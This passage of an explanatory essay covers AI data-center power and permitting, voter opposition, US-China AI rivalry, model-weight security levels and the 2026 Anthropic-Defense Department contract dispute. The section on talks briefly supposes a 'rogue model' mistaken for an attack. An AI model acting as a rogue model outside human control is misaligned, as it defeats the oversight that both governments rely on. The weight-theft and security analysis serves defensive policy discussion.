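Power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centers. A data center usually takes one to three years, and xAI took 122 days to fit out its first Memphis cluster in an existing factory. A gas plant can take three to six years, much of it spent waiting for turbines. A long transmission line takes around ten years. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service 15 and 16 years after their owner applied for a license.

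Waiting for power costs a lab far more than the power itself. Suppose two-thirds of the $38 billion that Epoch AI gives for a one-gigawatt site goes on chips and other equipment with a useful life of five years. If the finished site has no power for a year, the owner wastes a year of that equipment's life, worth about $5 billion. A year's electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $530 million, roughly a tenth as much. A lab should therefore be willing to accept expensive conditions from anyone who can connect it a year sooner.

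### Faster permits and federal land

President Trump's main attempt to speed up construction is *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order issued on July 23. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. Any of these projects qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

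The order gives qualifying projects lighter environmental review. Federal agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, but they can exempt types of action that rarely do much harm. The order directs them to find or create such exemptions for data centers. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review, on the ground that the government does not then substantially control the project.

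The order also gives projects a way into FAST-41, a 2015 program under which federal agencies commit to a public timetable for their permits. In June 2026, the Portsmouth campus became the first project in its computing category to join, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The timetable makes delays visible and easier to challenge, but it does not guarantee approval.

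Land gives the government more to bargain with. In 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as candidates for data centers, most of them laboratories or former weapons plants, and it later picked four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Many of the sites already have transmission lines and water supplies, because enriching uranium took large amounts of power. But that work also left some of the sites contaminated. At Paducah, Kentucky, the department expects its cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie warns bidders that the government leases such land "as is, where is".

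The terms make the developer pay for nearly everything. At the Idaho site, the Department of Energy offered no funding and left the developer to pay for design, construction, operation and dismantling, with rent mainly in cash, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). At Portsmouth, SB Energy is spending $4.2 billion on transmission lines and has promised to make spare power available to the grid, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The lines cost $420 million per gigawatt, about 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Japan is putting $33.3 billion into the gas plants under a trade deal with the United States. The department also says the campus "could have dedicated support" for research, including in national security, but this is not a commitment.

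The investment firm Brookfield will run a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah. The energy company NextEra will supply it with 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, and surplus power will go to the regional grid. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the completion date, almost six years after the department first asked for offers. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power contract, even though the federal government owns the land.

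The department can also decline to lease. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department invited proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, but by August 2026 had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky and was not accepting those proposals.

In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne to develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion. The developers pay for construction and operation but not for the land, and the Army receives computing capacity in exchange, according to 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power"), which draws on Financial Times reporting. In November the Army offered 25-year leases at nine more bases. It wants power plants with data centers attached, will consider power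 plants alone, and will reject proposals for data centers alone, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026). Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026).

### Grid connections and emergency orders

Most data centers are on private land and connect to the ordinary grid, which the federal government and the states both regulate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. States regulate retail sales, local distribution and where power plants go. They have traditionally treated data centers as retail customers, like factories.

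In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to shift that line. He directed FERC to consider a rule giving it jurisdiction over all connections of large loads, defined as customers that draw more than 20 MW, to the interstate transmission system. FERC did less than he wanted. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their existing rules for large customers. These operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of American demand. FERC set its threshold at 50 MW and left each region room to write its own rules. Wilson and Li think this approach will hold up better if states sue. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

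The orders offer large customers quicker and more predictable connections. Operators would study most requests within 60 to 90 days, and a data center willing to cut its use when the grid is short of power could connect before all the upgrades were finished. In return, customers would commit money toward new lines early, so that households and other businesses would not pay for them if the data center never opened or used less power than planned.

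State authority still limits what the federal government can arrange. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed to cut power to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, five grid operators had filed reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM now proposes to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

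These rules would be a poor tool for controlling a particular lab. They apply to every customer above the threshold, including car factories, and federal law forbids transmission terms that unduly favor or disadvantage anyone.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary a blunter power, to order power plants to run when the grid faces an emergency. In May 2025 Wright used it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open days before it was due to close, and he later renewed the order several times. Such an order doesn't help a lab directly, but it leaves more power on the grid for everyone, and other customers share the cost. During a winter storm in January 2026, Wright used the same section to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers. This gave the federal government power over the data centers' equipment, but only for the length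 of the emergency, and it did not extend to the models inside.

### Voters and electricity bills

The federal government has tried to speed up data center construction, while many towns have tried to stop it. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose the restrictive option in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

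In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) writes that everywhere else voters banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) is more mixed. Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Other measures among the 40 changed zoning, required a public vote on big projects or refused to rezone land, and nine were nonbinding. Still, Mahoney reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that opponents of data centers won 77% of the vote overall. Opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water and air pollution.

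Ohio, home of the Portsmouth campus, had 21 of the 41 measures. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate a $15 billion campus, had already voted in April by about two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

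Local opposition to data centers can increase the federal role. If towns block them on private sites, federal land becomes more valuable, because local zoning generally does not bind the government there, though it is less clear whether it binds a private tenant. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming local opposition as one of the administration's aims in offering the sites. Forty-one local votes are too few to close the country to data centers, but if opposition like Ohio's spread to a dozen large states, federal land would be much harder to do without.

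The White House responded to anger over electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" all the power their data centers need, pay for the grid upgrades, and keep paying for that capacity even if they don't use it. In the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the White House also asks them to hire locally and, where possible, to share their backup generators during shortages. More than 200 others signed in July, including 23 governors, over 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers, by MeriTalk's count.

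Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* points out that the pledge is not binding and seems to carry no penalty. Parts of it could still become enforceable. The Energy Department presents both Portsmouth and Paducah as projects that follow the pledge, so a lease or power contract could make its terms binding. The early payments that FERC wants from large customers would do much the same for grid upgrades. The companies have good reason to accept this, because even the full cost of their power is small compared with the cost of a year's delay.

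### Approvals or control

So far, energy dependence has led to faster approvals but only a little government control. Federal agencies have asked for rent, transmission lines, surplus electricity, backup power and, at the two Army sites, computing capacity. None of the published terms gives officials a say in what a lab trains or releases.

The government could ask for more in return for land. President Biden's order of January 14, 2025, on AI infrastructure would have had agencies lease federal sites to developers who matched their electricity demand with clean power. It also called for security safeguards and for evaluations of the national security implications of models developed at those sites, so the leases would have given the government a way to inspect models. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before anyone had built anything under it.

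The administration has probably asked for so little mainly because it is in a hurry. It wants data centers built quickly, partly because China is adding power plants so fast, and every extra condition gives a developer a reason to build elsewhere. Strict conditions on a federal loan might also delay a project by bringing back the environmental review the agency was trying to avoid, because the July 2025 exemption for federal aid applies only if the government does not substantially control how the money is used.

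The deals also put a developer between the government and the labs. OpenAI is a tenant of SB Energy at Portsmouth, and at Paducah the department chose Brookfield without naming any lab as a user. A developer can pass the government's conditions on to its tenant, but only if the government includes them before the lease is signed. If officials try to add conditions later, a developer with a 25-year contract can go to court.

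The government is more likely to gain control through its discretion over individual projects. Cabinet secretaries can choose which projects qualify for fast treatment, and the Energy Department can take up one site and drop another. An administration in a dispute with a lab could leave the lab's projects waiting, and outsiders would find it hard to tell retaliation from ordinary delay. Each idle gigawatt costs $5 billion a year, so even a hint of retaliation might change a lab's behavior. A shortage of electricity gives officials leverage, but they would need some other reason to want control, such as military need or fear of a dangerous model.

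### Generating power on site or building abroad

A lab can avoid some of these decisions by generating its own electricity. In PJM's region, a data center that gets most of its power from a plant next door can take a less reliable grid connection and may avoid costly upgrades and long waits, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

On-site power plants involve other regulators. Gas turbines need air permits, and xAI's turbines in Memphis drew years of protest over pollution and weak public oversight. A large gas plant also needs a pipeline. The 9.2 GW of gas generation planned at Portsmouth would burn about 1.5 billion cubic feet a day at full power, more than 1% of US production, and FERC must approve any new interstate pipeline that supplies the plant. An on-site reactor would not need a pipeline, but it would need a federal license. In May 2025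 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which shortens licensing but not construction.

Labs that build data centers abroad avoid the limits of American grids and opposition from American voters. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, where the government can supply land and power without a local referendum. The lab then depends on a foreign state for electricity, and it still needs the US government's permission, because shipping advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates requires a US export license. The Commerce Department can attach security conditions to that license, including rules on who may use the chips. These conditions restrict a lab's work more than any of the published terms for Portsmouth or Paducah.

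## Competition between states

Rivalry with China could give officials a reason to use their leverage over the labs. Advanced AI may change which countries are strongest, militarily and economically, and a rival may build it first or steal the weights of a model that an American lab has built. On this argument, the government steps in because private companies spend too little on preventing theft and cannot direct a country's strategy.

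### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the one the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading country might even defeat a nuclear power, using better sensors to find the other side's submarines and tiny drones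 to disable its missiles before launch.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building more than the United States and stealing American ideas. China could already make chips on a 7-nanometer process, like the one used for Nvidia's A100, and in a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American labs had better algorithms. He thought this might soon give them the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but only if they kept the algorithms secret. He warned that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

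In *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that startups cannot handle superintelligence. A private lab probably can't protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. Competing labs would also struggle to agree on a pause if a safety test gave worrying results, and he finds it absurd that a chief executive or a nonprofit board should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He therefore expects a government project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. Instead of being nationalized, the labs might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while Congress pays for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks it is the only sane option.

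The argument depends most on its claim about military power. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, argues that Aschenbrenner's case that human-level AI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies a further assumption, that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

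By Aschenbrenner's own numbers, the size of the lead matters a lot. If AI compresses a century of military progress into ten years, a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A three-month lead is worth only two and a half years, and rival powers have often lived with gaps of that size. He says that months could be enough if AI improves itself very quickly, but that requires a speedup well beyond tenfold. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, while a country with better AI models would still have to turn them into working equipment.

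In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that equals or exceeds people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which lists this recommendation first among its ten most important.

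Under the commission's proposal, AI labs could have remained private, whereas the Manhattan Project, from which the proposal took its name, built government-owned laboratories and factories. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest priority in the defense ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

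The commission also assumed that there was a race to win. The Cairo Review describes Beijing's "AI Plus" policy as an effort to spread AI through industry, services and science instead of confining it to a single weapons program. If that is right, the race may not exist yet, and a crash program in the United States might start it.

### How hard it is to protect model weights

Theft matters because a thief gets the model without paying to develop it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, interviewed 32 experts for the report and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop.

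| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keeping weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
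| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks companies may also need help from the intelligence agencies to reach SL4 (Belfield, 2024, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). RAND's experts disagreed widely about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

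Weights are easier to protect than other secrets because the limit on outgoing data makes them slow to copy. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief would need about 32 days to copy them at one megabyte per second, and almost nine years at ten kilobytes per second. The limit does little to protect a good idea about how to train a model, which an engineer can explain in a conversation. A later RAND report makes this point about what it calls algorithmic insights, the secrets that Aschenbrenner most feared losing. Even a government could protect them only by controlling people, through vetting, monitoring and restrictions on leaving.

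A private SL5 program may also fall short in vetting its staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements written with help from security staff at several labs. The requirements are based on an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in isolated enclaves, each inside one building, and anyone entering the most sensitive areas unescorted would need the highest of five levels of vetting. But a company cannot use the government's clearance system without a suitable contract or a new law, and the draft does not settle whether private vetting is good enough. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

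The labs seem to be well short of that. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none met SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the drafting group, later estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. It also reports a breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the method was not sophisticated. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. That is plausible, given the labs' defenses, but outsiders have no good way to check it.

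Companies have a reason to spend less on security than would be best for the country. Suppose a program costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $20 billion and the country $200 billion, the program is worth $2 billion to the lab and $20 billion to the country. A lab that considers only its own losses will not fund it. Strict security also slows research, and rivals that skip it will release products sooner. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development, and concludes that government involvement is probably necessary.

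This is a good argument for government money or rules, but not for government ownership. The state could pay for the program, require it of everyone, or vet the staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to develop the missing tools. IFP, the think tank that published the essay, would have them ready in advance without necessarily using them all at once. Government control also doesn't guarantee secrecy. RAND's examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies.

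### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Suppose two states each decide whether to leave their labs private or take control of them. In the table, the first number in each pair is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B leaves labs private | B takes control |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves labs private** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
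| **A takes control** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B leaves its labs private, A gets 4 by taking control and 3 by holding back. If B takes control, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. A does better by taking control either way, and so does B. Both therefore take control and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, since each state gains by breaking the promise.

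If a state gets 2 instead of 4 for taking control alone, doing so brings no advantage. When B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by taking control, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual control is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to take control prefers 2 to 1. The outcome then depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from holding back and 2 from taking control, so A does better by holding back if *p* is above one half.

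More generally, if being the only state to take control is worth T, holding back is better only when *p* > 1/(4 − T). At T = 2.5, the state must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. At T = 3 or more, holding back is never strictly better, however sure the state is.

Repetition can sustain restraint even when T is 4. Suppose the states choose again every year, and if one abandons restraint, its rival responds by taking control permanently. The state that abandons restraint gains 1 point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later year (2 instead of 3). If the contest has at least an even chance of continuing each year, the expected losses are at least as large as the gain. But a decisive advantage would end the contest, leaving no later years in which to punish that state. Whether repetition can sustain restraint therefore depends heavily on whether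 Aschenbrenner is right that a lead can be decisive.

The table doesn't show that governments can take control by degrees, that they often can't tell what the other has done, or that labs may race each other regardless of who owns them. It is still useful for identifying which facts to look for: whether taking control makes a country's labs faster, how long a lead lasts and how much power it brings, and whether each government can see what the other is doing.

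### Would taking control help a country win?

The R Street Institute argues against public stakes on the grounds that the United States leads because its companies are private. This argument also affects the payoffs in the table, since a takeover that drove away researchers and slowed decisions would lower the payoff from taking control, perhaps to below 3. The Cairo Review raises this worry about China, where a nationalized lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The same could happen in the United States. Even milder intervention has drawbacks, and RAND warns in another report that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and harm American competitiveness.

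The American lead is consistent with this view but does not prove it. Until recently no government had tried to build a frontier model on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so there is no public project to compare with these companies. American labs also have more money and better chips than Chinese ones, which would help them under almost any form of ownership.

The lead is not very long either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored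 lower, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Other measurements suggest a somewhat longer gap. Epoch AI found an average of about four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. If that pattern still holds, public scores make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Public scores also leave out models that American labs have not made generally available, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The American lead therefore seems to be between three months and a year.

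A short American lead strengthens the fear that China might get ahead, but it also makes a lead less valuable to either country, because the other would soon catch up. In July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within weeks. Moonshot, which developed the model, is a private company, so its success is some evidence against the view that only a state project could challenge the American labs.

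How Moonshot got so close is disputed. American labs and three US agencies, including the NSA, have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After Two Months of Silence From Chinese Models, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?"; 佘, 2026) counters that K3.1 Pro improved even after American labs had strengthened their defenses. Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own changes to the model's design. The improvement is some evidence against the claim that Chinese labs can only copy, though Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

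If distillation is important, neither securing the model weights nor buying the labs will preserve the lead, because anyone who sells access to a model also sells answers that a rival can use to train its own. The government would have to limit who can use the best models, which gives it a reason to want authority over their release. But the Cairo Review argues that after Washington temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, foreign customers had more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can switch off.

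Export controls let the government compete without intervening in the labs. They slow the rival down, while a takeover is meant to speed up domestic development. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which it can do because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas even the controlled goods used in nuclear programs have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

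Washington has applied its controls on chip exports to China unevenly. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and that summer it let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that he would allow Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licenses for the H200 case by case. A government that believed a few months' lead in AI would decide the balance of power would probably not sell its rival better chips for a share of the revenue. Officials either did not believe this or thought that keeping China dependent on American chips mattered more.

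### Misreading, deterrence and talks

Each government has to judge the other's intentions from the outside, and the Cairo Review warns that each misreads the other's softer measures as militarization. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values stand in its way. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. In the second game, where restraint requires a *p* above one half, such misreadings could be enough to prevent restraint. A state that left its labs private but signed a few classified contracts might convince its rival that it had taken control of them.

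Lab leaders who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons may want safety rules, but Beijing can misread the comparison as a statement of American intent, particularly if it already assumes that the labs and the government work together. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the analogy, pointing out that people use his company's chips for video games and medical imaging. His commercial interest in selling chips does not make him wrong.

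Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang trust threats more than better understanding. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", modeled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking data centers. Knowing this, no state would try. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would notice it and try to stop it.

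In the table, sabotage lowers the payoff from moving first. If a wrecked project is worth nothing and sabotage works with probability *s*, taking control alone is worth 4(1 − *s*), which is less than 3 once *s* exceeds one quarter. So the threat doesn't have to be very reliable, but it does have to be believable, which is harder. A rival must notice the dangerous project in time and be willing to risk a war over it. Bombing a data center on American soil is a much bigger step than stealing from one. A wrong guess about the purpose of a training run could also start the conflict deterrence is meant to prevent.

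Deterrence is also not a clear reason to prefer private ownership. A rival who fears superintelligence has as much reason to sabotage a company's project as a government's. The company would then want the state to guard its data centers, and the state would want a say in any training run that might provoke an attack. The proposal argues against a single crash program, but it could still lead governments to become more involved in the labs' work.

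Aschenbrenner doubts that an agreement could do better. He argues that if both governments understood what superintelligence meant, each would fear that the other was about to break out of the deal, and so would break out first. He would rather have the democracies lead by a wide margin and then set rules for everyone else. Belfield proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies, with an international agency to inspect frontier developers. Countries that refused inspection could not import advanced chips. Access to these chips would give China something in return for restraint, but it becomes less valuable as China learns to make its own.

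The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. According to the Cairo Review, they discussed a possible dialogue on frontier AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

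None of this limits what either government may do with its labs. A promise about human control concerns how armies use AI, and a government could keep that promise while running every lab in the country. The incident channel is probably more useful, because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident or a rogue model for an attack. To make restraint by both sides more likely, the governments would have to exchange information they now keep secret, such as the size and purpose of their largest training runs.

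## Military reliance on private models

Rivalry with China makes the US military want the best AI models, and private companies make them, so the military comes to depend on suppliers it doesn't control. Once it adopts a company's model, contractors build software around it and security officials approve it for classified networks. Replacing the model then takes months, and the company's terms of use limit what the military can do. Officials who want to go beyond those terms can change supplier or seek assured access, a right to use the model that the company cannot restrict or withdraw.

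The Cairo Review predicts that once frontier models are central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand guaranteed use of them and the right to override the company. The best test of this prediction so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### Anthropic's two red lines

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a mostly undisputed history of the relationship. The Defense Department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement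 worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or block a use it disliked.

In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

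Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the red lines in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law does not meet either objection, because it would not prevent Claude's errors or close gaps in the law.

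The department replied that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Having to make such a call during an operation would be a serious handicap. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits.

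Distrust grew after a second incident, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

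### From ultimatum to designation

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses." If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who was present, and the government did not dispute it in court. The supply-chain risk label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

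Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

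Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found it difficult to reconcile that email with Michael's memo from two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat.

### Two laws and two courts

The law firm Jones Walker explains that Hegseth had used two laws, and that Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Anthropic won one case and lost the other, largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

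| | 2011 defense supply-chain law | 2018 federal procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She held that the 2011 law is aimed at covert sabotage, and that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from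 all business with Anthropic. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the department, thinks the judge gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agrees that national security should not end judicial review, but he objects to a supplier of critical software reserving control over lawful military uses.

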